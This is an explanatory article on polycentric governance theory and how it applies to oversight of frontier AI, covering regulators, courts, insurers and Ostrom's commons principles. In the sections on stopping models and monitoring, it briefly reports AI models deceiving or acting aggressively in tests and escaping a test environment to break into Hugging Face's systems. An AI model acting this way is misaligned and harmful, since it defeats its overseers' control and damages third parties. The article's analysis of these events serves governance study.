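# Polycentric governance and distributed responsibility for AI safety

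## What polycentric governance is

Polycentric governance is rule by several formally independent centers of authority that overlap and adjust to one another under some shared rules. A center of authority is any body that can permit, forbid, inspect, penalize, price or publicly judge what someone does, so courts and insurers can qualify as well as regulators. The idea comes from research around 1960 on American city government. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up because many public and private bodies have some power over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available.

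For AI safety, polycentric governance raises the question of whether the public is safer when one body or several can block a model's release. Suppose a company is about to release a model that is dangerous, though nobody yet knows this for certain. When a single agency examines the model and decides, an error by that agency lets the model out. If a national regulator, a state attorney general, an insurer and an outside auditor can each object, one sound objection may be enough to stop the release.

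Having four bodies check an AI model is not necessarily safer than having one. Each may check less carefully because the others are there, and all four may rely on the same flawed test. An auditor who can only publish a critical report may object without changing anything. The four may also delay a harmless model. Much depends on how they deal with one another, which is the subject of polycentric governance theory.

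### The 1961 definition

Political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and economist Charles Tiebout developed the idea in response to a reform movement. Cities, counties, special districts and state agencies all governed the same people in a typical American metropolitan area. Reformers considered this pathological and proposed a merger into one large government, nicknamed Gargantua. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) replied that critics should find out how the existing arrangement worked before calling it pathological.

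In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used "polycentric" to describe many centers of decision making that are "formally independent of each other." These centers form a system only to the extent that they take one another into account. They may do so by competing, making contracts, cooperating, or turning to a mechanism for resolving conflicts.

Formal independence means that no center can revoke another's powers at will. The three authors left it to observation in each case whether the centers also behave independently.

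An organization chart doesn't readily show how governments take each other into account. The Lakewood Plan is a good example. Under the plan, named after a city that incorporated in 1954, new cities bought municipal services from Los Angeles County instead of setting up their own departments. The county came to sell policing in units, each consisting of one patrol car on continuous duty and its supporting services, at a stated price. A city that disliked the terms could provide the service itself or, for work such as street sweeping, hire a private firm. The county changed its procedures in response to pressure from these customers rather than from a higher authority.

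The 1961 text, as later scholars quote it, has "central mechanisms" for settling conflicts, while the reprint in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991) has "mediating mechanisms". The difference matters because a central mechanism suggests an authority above the parties, whereas a mediator can be anyone they accept. The essay's own cases lean toward "central". Water suppliers who pumped from the same underground basins in southern California took their disputes to the state courts, and the rulings became much of the region's water policy, so even the founding example of polycentric governance had a higher authority, at least for disputes.

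In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom conceded that the 1961 essay had neglected the general system of rules within which the centers adjust to one another. He took this element from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had described markets and the judiciary as polycentric orders. Traders in a market can act independently only because someone enforces property rights and contracts. In the opposite arrangement, a monocentric system, one office or body has final authority over making, enforcing and changing the law. The counterpart in AI governance would be a lead actor, a single body with final authority over a set of safety decisions.

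Ostrom also saw that a polycentric system can become centralized without any change in its formal structure. For example, a party boss who controls all the separate offices can direct them.

A system can fit the definition of polycentric and still work badly. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues declined to judge in advance whether many governments would work better than one. By Ostrom's account, efficient performance depends on units whose size matches the problem, cooperation when joint action is beneficial, and a forum for resolving conflicts. In southern California, for example, Pasadena had severe smog but governed too small an area to control it. Counties formed air pollution districts, but these also proved too small, and the state took on a growing role. Ostrom and his colleagues acknowledged that some matters may affect most of the world's population. A dangerous AI model could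 well be such a matter, in which case any national or state regulator would have too small a jurisdiction to control it.

### Neighboring terms

Governance is fragmented when several decision-making centers do not take account of one another. For example, if a city discharges its sewage downstream of its own boundary, and the people affected have no voice in the decision, governance of the river is fragmented even if many governments share it.

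Under plain decentralization, a center delegates authority to its branches and can take it back. In a national post office, for example, district managers may have wide discretion, but headquarters can overrule them, so there is still only one center.

Federalism is more similar to polycentric governance. The political scientist William Riker, whom Ostrom quotes, defined it as two levels of government over the same land and people, each autonomous in at least one area, with some guarantee of that autonomy. The United States and its states fit this definition. Polycentric governance is broader because its centers need not be governments or be arranged in levels. For example, a private water company, a city and a court can all belong to the same system. A country can also be formally federal but monocentric in practice. Ostrom's example is the Soviet Union, which was called a union of republics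 although the Communist Party leadership ran all of it.

The last term, regime complex, comes from international relations and means a set of partly overlapping international institutions on one subject, with none ranked above the others. Plant genetic resources are a standard example, because the patent rules of the World Trade Organization, the Convention on Biological Diversity and a treaty under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization all affect who may use and own seeds. The term covers institutions that adjust to one another as well as institutions that contradict one another, so a regime complex can be polycentric or merely fragmented.

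### Water and police

The idea first drew support from the history of California's water supply. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct on its own and used the water to make adjoining communities give up their own governments and join the city. This caused enough resentment to block later projects that lacked consent. For the next large supply, from the Colorado River, the cities negotiated through the League of California Cities, which served as neutral ground. They then formed a joint body, the Metropolitan Water District, which put the new aqueduct into operation.

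Groundwater raised a different problem. Pumpers were overdrawing a coastal basin, and seawater was seeping into it. Water companies, city utilities and oil companies met in a private association, faced one another in court, and eventually asked the legislature and the voters to create a special district to replenish the basin.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize, studied that basin early in her career. Her best-known work is her eight design principles for managing shared resources. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) reviewed the water studies of the 1960s and concluded that public and private agencies had found productive ways to manage water at several scales, and that the lack of a clear hierarchy had not led to chaos. The histories don't show how a single well-run authority would have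 done in the same place.

The police studies came closer to a direct comparison. In the early 1970s, researchers compared the service that residents received in similar neighborhoods in and around cities such as Indianapolis and St. Louis, some served by a large department and others by a small one. Elinor Ostrom reports that they never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in the same metropolitan area in direct services to citizens.

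National commissions had proposed cutting the number of metropolitan police agencies by as much as 90 percent, without citing evidence that this would help. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976) then reported a much larger survey in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery*. They sampled 80 of the 200 metropolitan areas that had fewer than 1.5 million people and lay within one state. They counted 1,454 agencies that provided patrol, traffic control or criminal investigation, and mapped which agency did what for whom.

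The agencies rarely duplicated each other's work. A small-town force might patrol from eight in the morning until midnight, and the county sheriff then took over. City and county police seldom patrolled a freeway that the state police covered. A few specialist agencies provided the costly services, and only 83 did crime laboratory work for all 80 areas. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help outside their own territory.

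Small forces also have a larger share of their people on patrol. *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), by the same three authors, compared municipal departments at ten in the evening. The median department with 5 to 10 officers had one officer on patrol for fewer than 2,400 residents. In departments with more than 150 officers, the median was one for more than 4,200. The book warned against concluding that small departments protect people better, since nobody had yet shown what the extra patrols achieve.

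In *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987), the federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations challenged decades of warnings about fragmented local government. The police research had also encouraged community policing, which ties officers closely to the neighborhoods they serve. In *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015) cite later evidence that wide-scale community policing has been generally ineffective, and they blame the strategic interplay between federal, state and local law enforcement. If they are right, interactions between centers of authority can undo what each center does well on its own.

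The main limit of this evidence for AI safety is that it comes mostly from everyday services such as water supply and police patrol. Patrols go out every night, so a department can compare its results with a neighbor's and correct a mistake within weeks. Rare disasters don't provide such a regular record to learn from. The figures on emergency help are the most relevant, but they concern agencies that assist one another after trouble has started, and the harder task with a dangerous model is to prevent the trouble.

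### Claims and charges

Elinor Ostrom's 2010 article, which argues that climate policy should not wait for a global treaty, gives the most complete short list of the advantages of polycentric governance. Participants can use local knowledge that a distant authority lacks. They learn by trial and error, from their own attempts and one another's, and they monitor one another. They can also build trust, which matters because people are more willing to make sacrifices for the common good when they believe that most others are doing the same.

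Writers on AI have claimed further benefits for polycentric governance. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) claims that overlapping jurisdictions make a system more resilient because one safeguard can catch what another misses. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) claims that scattered veto points make a system harder for an industry to capture and bend to its own ends. It leaves the measures that would test this to future work, so for AI the claim is still a hypothesis.

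*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes a different argument, that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI governance, and that a distributed arrangement may suit the task better than a hierarchy anyway. The lack of a central body is a reason to make the best of many centers, but it doesn't show that they would be safer than a capable central body. That claim needs separate evidence.

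Critics usually object that polycentric governance leaves gaps no center covers, duplicates costs, allows blame-shifting, and slows joint action. The founders of the idea conceded much of this. Ostrom and colleagues observed that when pollution drifts across city limits, a city that enforces strict rules burdens its own firms but not their competitors next door, so each city uses the others' inaction to excuse its own. Informal agreements among local governments held only while the parties were nearly unanimous, because each could veto what it disliked. The negotiators also tended to work in secret and suppress information about their differences. Suppressing such information would be a serious fault in AI safety, where each body needs to hear the others' doubts about a model.

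The criticism that polycentric governance duplicates costs has the least support from the evidence, at least for policing. It may still hold for a developer who must pass five audits of the same model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that rule-making by a single actor would weaken legitimacy and effectiveness, but that poor coordination among many actors could fragment the rules.

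### Telling a system from a crowd

In *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, Michael McGinnis (2016), a political scientist and longtime colleague of the Ostroms, places governance systems on a scale. A system is fragmented if it merely has many centers with overlapping jurisdictions, "proto-polycentric" if the centers also adjust to one another, and fully polycentric if an overarching order and efficiency at every scale emerge as well. The last definition includes success, so a fair test of whether polycentric governance works has to classify systems only by how their centers are built and how they behave.

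The test works best on one actual decision, such as whether a particular AI model may go on sale:

1. Can at least two bodies act on the decision without permission from each other or from a common superior? If not, there is one center, perhaps with branch offices.
2. Does any single person, party or company control all of them in practice? If so, the arrangement is monocentric whatever the law provides.
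3. Has one body changed its conduct because of what another found or did? Evidence would be a warning that led to a new inspection, or an agreed division of work. Without any, the arrangement is fragmented.
4. When two of the bodies last disagreed, did a court, a joint board or a rule they both accepted settle the matter, and did both comply?

An arrangement that meets all four criteria is polycentric, but that does not show it is safe. The questions about conduct have to be answered from the record of what organizations did, because signed agreements are a poor guide. For example, half of the police agencies that both gave and received emergency help belonged to no mutual-aid agreement.

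## Who holds authority over frontier AI in late 2026

At least a dozen kinds of organization had some power over frontier AI developers in December 2026, but only a few could keep a dangerous model off the market. They had five kinds of power: stopping a release, demanding information, penalizing a developer afterwards, raising its costs, and publishing a judgment that customers and officials took seriously.

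Some of these powers are more useful than others against a catastrophe. A fine comes after the harm, so it protects people only if the threat of it deters the developer. A higher insurance premium comes earlier, but a rich company can pay it and carry on. Published criticism works only if readers with some power of their own act on it.

The table gives each body's powers as of December 2026. "By agreement" means that the developer can refuse.

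| Center of authority | Stop a release | Demand information | Penalize afterwards | Raise costs | Publish a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes, their own models | Yes, inside the company | Only staff and users | Only their own | Yes |
| US Commerce Department and its AI testing center | Yes, through export controls | Export records; model access by agreement | Yes, for export violations | Yes, through export licensing | Yes, but the center has stopped |
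| Federal Trade Commission | By order or through a court | Yes | Yes, mainly for breaking an order | Yes, through investigations | Yes |
| US states | Through a court | Yes | Yes, through a court | Yes, through legal duties | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Yes, in the EU market | Yes, including model access | Yes | Yes, through legal duties | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | By agreement | No | No | Yes |
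| China's regulators | Yes, before public launch | Yes | Yes | Yes, through testing and registration | Yes |
| Courts | Yes, if someone sues | Yes, during a case | Yes | Yes, through damages | Yes, in rulings |
| Insurers | No | As a condition of cover | No | Yes, through premiums and exclusions | Rarely |
| Standards bodies | No | No | No | Yes, if laws or buyers adopt a standard | No |
| Outside evaluators | No | By agreement | No | No | Yes, within the terms of access |
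| International forums | No | By agreement | No | No | Yes |

### Who can stop a model

Developers have the most direct control. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that on September 28 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, after poor results in safety tests.

Three governments can also stop a model. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

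Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The assessment has focused on political and other forbidden content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model could not help someone build a weapon. American and European law has no such requirement before launch, and officials there have to notice a danger before they can act on it.

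A judge can also restrain a developer, but only if someone sues. Florida's attorney general tried this on September 28, seeking a temporary injunction against OpenAI on the grounds that the company's safeguards were too weak.

All of these powers are better suited to product launches than to the accidents of 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports several cases of unreleased models breaking into websites, or behaving deceptively or aggressively during tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Blocking a release would not have prevented the break-in, and only OpenAI could have ended the test in time.

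### Information and penalties

Many more bodies can demand documents or punish a company afterwards. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers whose models pose what the EU calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, had to answer extra questions. US states can use consumer protection law and newer statutes on frontier AI. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

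The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, is applying its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, granted by Congress in 1938, to AI developers. The agency opened a probe of them in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, Curi reports, and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. This authority suits cases where a company exaggerates how safe its model is. It is harder to use against a company that openly admits a danger and goes ahead anyway, although the agency could try to show that the practice is unfair.

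Very few bodies can require a developer to let them examine its model. The AI Office can require access for an evaluation, and Chinese regulators can require technical help with an inspection. Britain may gain similar powers. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government tabled a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Other testers see only what the developer agrees to show them.

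Authority over frontier AI therefore overlaps unevenly. A company that misleads its customers may have to answer to the FTC, dozens of states, private plaintiffs and the AI Office at once, but it may not need anyone's permission to run a risky experiment on its own computers.

### Legal authority and real capacity

Different institutions mostly hold legal power and technical capacity. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organization inside a government department, reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources, and leading companies let it test models before release. But it cannot require them to do so or block a model that does badly.

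The AI Office has the opposite problem. Its safety and compliance units are small for the job of examining the most advanced models of every developer that sells in Europe, even with the new posts it expects. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit at 36 in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. A panel of 60 independent experts advises them.

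The US testing center, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of CAISSI's parent institute was acting director.

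Outside partners can make up for some of this. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Congress may also help. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). For now, the Commerce Department can force a model off the market but may have to rely on outside tests to decide whether to do so.

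### Which centers are independent

Governments are independent of one another. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China cannot revoke each other's powers, and American states hold theirs under their own constitutions.

The independence of AI oversight within the US executive branch is doubtful. The Commerce secretary invited two White House officials to co-manage the testing center in the spring, and the administration planned by October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Congress made the FTC an independent commission, but President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025. Its chair now also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which the president created to coordinate federal AI policy.

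This resembles Vincent Ostrom's case of the party boss, who directs offices that remain separate on paper. Some people quoted by ABC News fear that political pressure could alter or mute the testing center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both may be right, but the Commerce Department, its testing center and the FTC should probably be counted as one center of authority with several sets of powers, not as independent safeguards.

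The states have acted more independently. Florida's attorney general, a Republican, went to court the day before AI companies signed a pledge with President Trump to regulate themselves. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

Outside evaluators are independent of governments but not of the companies they test. An evaluator that needs a developer's consent for future tests has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. The British institute is in a similar position, despite its government backing.

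### How they deal with one another

Centers have sometimes shared their work. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. The American center has since stopped publishing its reports, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that same month but kept it from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without access to tests and criteria, a state or foreign regulator cannot build on them.

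The Hugging Face breach exposed the same weakness in Europe. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. In Florida, the attorney general's request for an injunction cited an Axios story about security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed. Officials are learning from journalists and company blogs what they would learn through official channels in a better-connected system. In October the Super Intelligence Force announced that all developers must report incidents immediately, which could help the federal government but does not by itself inform anyone else.

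Rules seem to spread more easily than test results. New York, for example, brought its frontier AI statute into line with California's, but no agreement obliges the EU, Britain or the United States to accept another's safety tests. Officials do meet internationally. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, lists itself, the G7, the G20 and the international network of AI safety institutes among the forums where the AI Office represents the European Commission. Attendance alone doesn't show that these meetings changed anyone's decisions.

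### Who settles disputes

Within a single jurisdiction, a court can settle most disputes. A developer can challenge an AI Act fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. If a company resists an FTC subpoena, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Federal courts also decide whether a state's AI law conflicts with federal law.

The EU has tried to prevent some disputes by dividing enforcement in advance. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office enforces the transparency rules and bans for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities handle most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles those that EU institutions use. An amending law, in force since July 27, made the AI Office solely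 responsible for the first group, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The division works only if every authority exists, but Gao reports that by March just 8 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

The United States has a polycentric system by the four-part test, though a lopsided one. States and courts can act against a developer without the president's permission, state attorneys general sue together, states copy one another's rules, and federal courts settle conflicts. Internationally, authority over frontier AI is closer to fragmented. If the US government cleared a model that the European Union wanted withdrawn, no court or joint board could settle the dispute. The developer could satisfy both by withdrawing the model only from Europe, but the model could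 still attack computers there while running in the United States.

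## Whether the rules that protect commons fit catastrophic AI risk

The lack of a world authority over frontier AI would matter less if developers and governments could restrain one another by agreement. Some fishing villages and irrigation districts have done this for generations, and Elinor Ostrom's account of how they did it is the best-tested part of the theory behind polycentric governance. Her account may not apply to catastrophic AI risk, because a village that overfishes for one season can usually try again the next, which may not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

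### What the commons would be

Access to a common-pool resource, such as ocean fish, is hard to restrict, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Access to a public good is just as hard to restrict, but one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. People tend to take too much from a common-pool resource and contribute too little to a public good.

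Safety from AI is a public good by this definition, since protecting one person from a dangerous model doesn't use up anyone else's protection. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little of it. A company pays for its own safety measures but can't capture all the benefit, and each company or country can hope that others will do the work. Ostrom's principles help only partly, because they are mainly about limiting what people take, although they also cover contributions to upkeep, such as labor on a canal.

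Public trust looks more like a fishery, because one company's scandal can reduce customers' and legislators' goodwill toward every developer, and no company can stop a rival from using that goodwill up. But trust depends on what people know, so a developer that conceals an accident preserves trust without reducing the danger. Rules that protect trust could therefore reward secrecy.

The best candidate for a commons in AI safety is the amount of risk that society can absorb. Similarly, a stable climate is a public good, but the atmosphere can safely absorb only so much carbon dioxide, and each country's emissions leave less room for the rest. Suppose governments would tolerate at most a 1 percent chance per year of an AI catastrophe. Ten developers could then each run a risk of about 0.1 percent. If one ran a risk of 0.8 percent, the other nine would have about 0.2 percent to share.

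Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, calls dangers of this kind "common-pool hazards". Berge and van Laerhoven (2011), in *Governing the Commons for two decades*, explain that these hazards arise when the use of a new technology puts people other than its users at risk.

Even the amount of risk society can absorb only loosely resembles a shared resource such as a fishery. Fishers can weigh a catch, but nobody can measure a model's share of the risk to a tenth of a percent. The limit on AI risk is also a political choice, whereas biology limits how many fish a stock can lose. And one reckless developer could use up all the acceptable risk with a single model.

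### The principles and their record

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared existing case studies of irrigation, forestry, fishing and grazing. The arrangements that had lasted differed in their specific rules but tended to share eight general principles.

Twenty years later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) collected 91 studies that had tested the principles directly or indirectly. It coded 77 cases for whether the community met each principle and whether it had managed its resource well over the long term. A case supports a principle if the community met it and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed.

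For each principle, the table gives the ratio of supporting to opposing cases, Stern's view of whether the principle applies to global commons, and a verdict for frontier AI.

| Principle | Supporting cases per opposing case (Cox and colleagues) | Applies to global commons (Stern) | Applies to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | 5.3 for users, 2.2 for the resource | No | To developers, but not to the danger |
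| 2. Rules that suit local conditions, and benefits in line with contributions | 5.0 for conditions, 10.0 for benefits | Possibly | Yes, but developers pass much of the risk to others |
| 3. A say for those affected by the rules | 2.8 | Yes | Only if it includes the public |
| 4. Monitoring, by people accountable to the users | 3.8 for monitoring, 11.7 for accountability | Yes | Partly, and with different accountability |
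| 5. Graduated sanctions | 2.3 | Yes | Only to survivable offenses |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 3.2 | Yes | Yes, but the international part is missing |
| 7. Users' right to make their own rules | 2.2 | Yes | Only to rules stricter than the law |
| 8. Nested layers of organization | 2.0 | Yes | Yes, but with a weak top layer |

Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means highly supportive, the 91 studies averaged 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

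These are correlations, and the causation may sometimes run the other way. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards tended to be in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was in trouble. Many case reports also lacked information on some principles, so each ratio is based on between 22 and 63 cases. The resources were mostly forests, fisheries, pastures and canals, where people usually have time to react.

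Nesting is the principle closest to polycentric governance, and it has the weakest support. It was present in 27 of 31 successes but also in 13 of 20 failures, and its association with success was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Stern had less evidence than Ostrom because there are few successfully managed global commons to compare. Stern reasoned instead from the differences between a village's resources and the planet's. The article's recommendations include investing in science, combining scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, engaging many types of institution, and planning for the rules to change. These additions seem sensible for AI, but they aren't based on a record of successes like the one behind Ostrom's original list.

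### Six principles that partly carry over

Villages with inshore fisheries have often protected their fish by keeping outsiders away. Frontier AI also has a fairly clear group of developers, because only a small number of firms build the most capable models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this makes their work relatively legible to the law. But the danger is not confined to any place or group, and developers have no right to keep a new rival out, though a government could do so, for example by requiring a license.

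Rules that ignore local conditions tend to fail. The municipality of Dhulikhel in Nepal banned all harvesting in a forest where villagers had customarily gathered leaf litter and fallen twigs. Few villagers complied, and the forest came under heavy pressure. A uniform ban on large AI models might meet similar resistance, so rules based on what a model can do have a better chance of working.

AI fits poorly with the other half of this principle, that benefits should be in line with contributions. In one Peruvian irrigation system, each farmer helps with maintenance in proportion to the land they irrigate. An AI developer keeps the revenue from a risky model while people everywhere bear much of the risk. Charging developers for outside testing in proportion to the computing power they use would be closer to the Peruvian arrangement.

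Ostrom's principle of giving those affected a say in the rules works differently when the users are not the main victims. Fishers who write lax rules lose their own livelihood, but AI companies would be writing rules that affect billions of people who had no part in making them. Stern therefore extends the principle to all interested and affected parties. For AI, this favors legislation and public consultation over self-regulation. Some critics of Ostrom's principle warn that powerful people can take control of a participatory process while keeping its formal procedures in place.

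Accessible dispute resolution is as useful for AI as for fishing. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and in 1999 the conflict turned violent and four people were shot. The national government stepped in to mediate only after the shootings, and its mediation had not yet proved workable when a researcher studied the case. AI disputes within one country can go to court, but a lawsuit is a slow way to decide whether a model is safe to release next week. A standing panel of technical experts could be faster, but it could settle disputes between governments only if they had first agreed to it.

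Giving AI developers the right to organize is riskier than giving it to villagers. Stern warns that local autonomy can be counterproductive in global commons, because users have incentives and opportunities to push their costs onto others. Governments could let developers agree on safety rules stricter than the law, and could ensure that competition law permits this, but they should not let developers replace the law with weaker rules.

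AI governance is already partly nested. A developer's internal rules operate under state, national or EU law, but the international forums above those laws can't compel anyone. The 2010 review's result for nesting was weak, so adding layers is unlikely to help much unless they do something useful.

### Seeing the danger in time

Monitors of a commons have to watch both the users and the resource. With AI, watching the users is probably easier. In another example from Peru, farmers irrigate one section of land at a time, so neighbors can see anyone who takes water out of turn. Large-scale computing is also hard to hide completely. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys projects that share data, computing power or models, and finds that monitoring is strong for computing because computing is easy to measure. A regulator could therefore require developers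 to register their largest training runs and have a fair chance of catching those who did not.

Monitoring is much harder for AI risk than for a fishery. Fishers notice when catches shrink, and some count the stock. In a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. AI risk has no equivalent stock to count. A model that could escape its developer's control may behave well until it does so, and a run of harmless releases is weak evidence of safety. Even if each release carried a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, 100 releases would have about a 5 percent chance of passing without one.

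A shrinking catch warns fishers that a fishery is in decline. The closest equivalent for AI is a near miss, such as when models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A failed safety test can also serve as a warning. Such warnings help only if developers report them and other people believe the reports. Berge and van Laerhoven summarize work by Henry and Dietz that distinguishes trust in what others will do from trust in the information they give. Henry and Dietz propose that people trust information more when it agrees with what they already believe. If so, a developer that is confident in its own models may discount a rival's warning about similar ones.

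The strongest finding in the 2010 review is that monitors were accountable to the users, or were users themselves, in 27 of 29 successes and in only one of nine failures. In Jylachitti, a second forest in Nepal, each household paid toward two guards, and the villagers supervised them. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no such control, and overharvesting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

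Copying this arrangement for AI would mean making inspectors answer to the developers, which would be a mistake. Villagers supervise a guard well because they suffer if the forest disappears. Developers would also suffer in a catastrophe, but until then they can profit from lax inspection. Stern's version makes monitors independent of the users and accountable to everyone affected. The evidence from villages supports this version only indirectly, because in a village the users and the people at risk are mostly the same.

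### Penalties after a first offense

Graduated sanctions start mild and increase with the seriousness or repetition of the offense. A farmer who takes water out of turn might pay a token fine the first time and lose access to the canal after several offenses. Starting mildly helps hold the community together, and it does little harm because the farmer has taken only some water.

Lenient penalties for first offenses are more dangerous when any offense could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each breach of an AI safety rule carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and a developer loses its license only after the third breach. Together, the three breaches carry about a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, and no later penalty can undo that harm.

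Many breaches are much less dangerous than this. A developer may miss a reporting deadline, skip a test on a weak model, or leave a computer poorly secured, usually without causing a disaster. Regulators can start with small penalties for these offenses and increase them for repeat offenders, as a village would. Ostrom's principle also considers how serious an offense is, so it would allow a regulator to suspend a developer immediately for secretly training a very powerful model, even for a first offense. But any penalty comes too late for the gravest acts, so someone has to be able to stop the developer beforehand.

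Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, similarly distinguishes rare catastrophes from commons problems, which societies can learn from experience to overcome. Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty as such, is the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes. It follows that a regulator should base penalties on the harm a breach could have caused, because a developer that skipped a vital test and got lucky has behaved as badly as one that skipped it and caused a disaster.

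The field evidence for graduated sanctions is fairly modest. They were present in 13 of 17 successful cases and 7 of 19 failed ones. Enforcement seems to matter more than the written scale of penalties. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had written graduated penalties, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

Garrido-Merchán rates graduated sanctions among the least developed parts of the governance of shared AI projects. In federated learning, for example, several organizations train a model together without pooling their raw data. The group can expel a member that misbehaves, but it has no milder penalty. Public authorities such as the European Commission have a wider range of penalties.

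### A small group of developers

People who apply Ostrom's principles to AI can reply that the comparison with global commons is too gloomy, because only a few companies build frontier AI, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. These companies can hire one another's staff, read one another's research and test one another's public models. Ostrom reported in 2010 that many small and medium-sized groups cooperate, contrary to the standard theory, and that a reputation for trustworthiness is central to sustained cooperation. With so few developers, each can learn which rivals keep their promises.

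Blomquist and colleagues add that a few powerful states might form what economists call a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a public good to pay for it even if nobody else contributes. A government that fears an AI catastrophe at home might fund safety research for that reason alone, and the rest of the world would benefit. They also warn that powerful states acting separately could speed up a race among themselves.

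The reply can be checked against the six features that local commons tend to share, as listed in Stern's comparison of local and global commons. Frontier AI clearly has one of them, a small number of users. It partly has another, a common culture and set of institutions, because several leading developers are American, though others are Chinese. Its scale is not local. A catastrophe would be a byproduct of building something useful, whereas damage to a local commons tends to result directly from what users set out to take. The costs fall largely on outsiders, and it is unsafe to learn about the worst outcomes from experience.

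AI companies also lack many of the ties that help villages cooperate, and each gains customers when another holds back a product. One study of water management in western Zimbabwe found that people preferred negotiating a consensus to imposing sanctions. The village that seemed most successful at managing its water also stood out for its other cooperative activities and its frequent social occasions.

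Recent work applying commons theory to AI has not yet tested the small-group argument on catastrophic risk. Garrido-Merchán discusses sharing the resources that go into AI, such as data and energy. *From Firms to Computation* treats Ostrom's principles as ways to change incentives inside companies that use AI agents. Its worked example adds graduated sanctions to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

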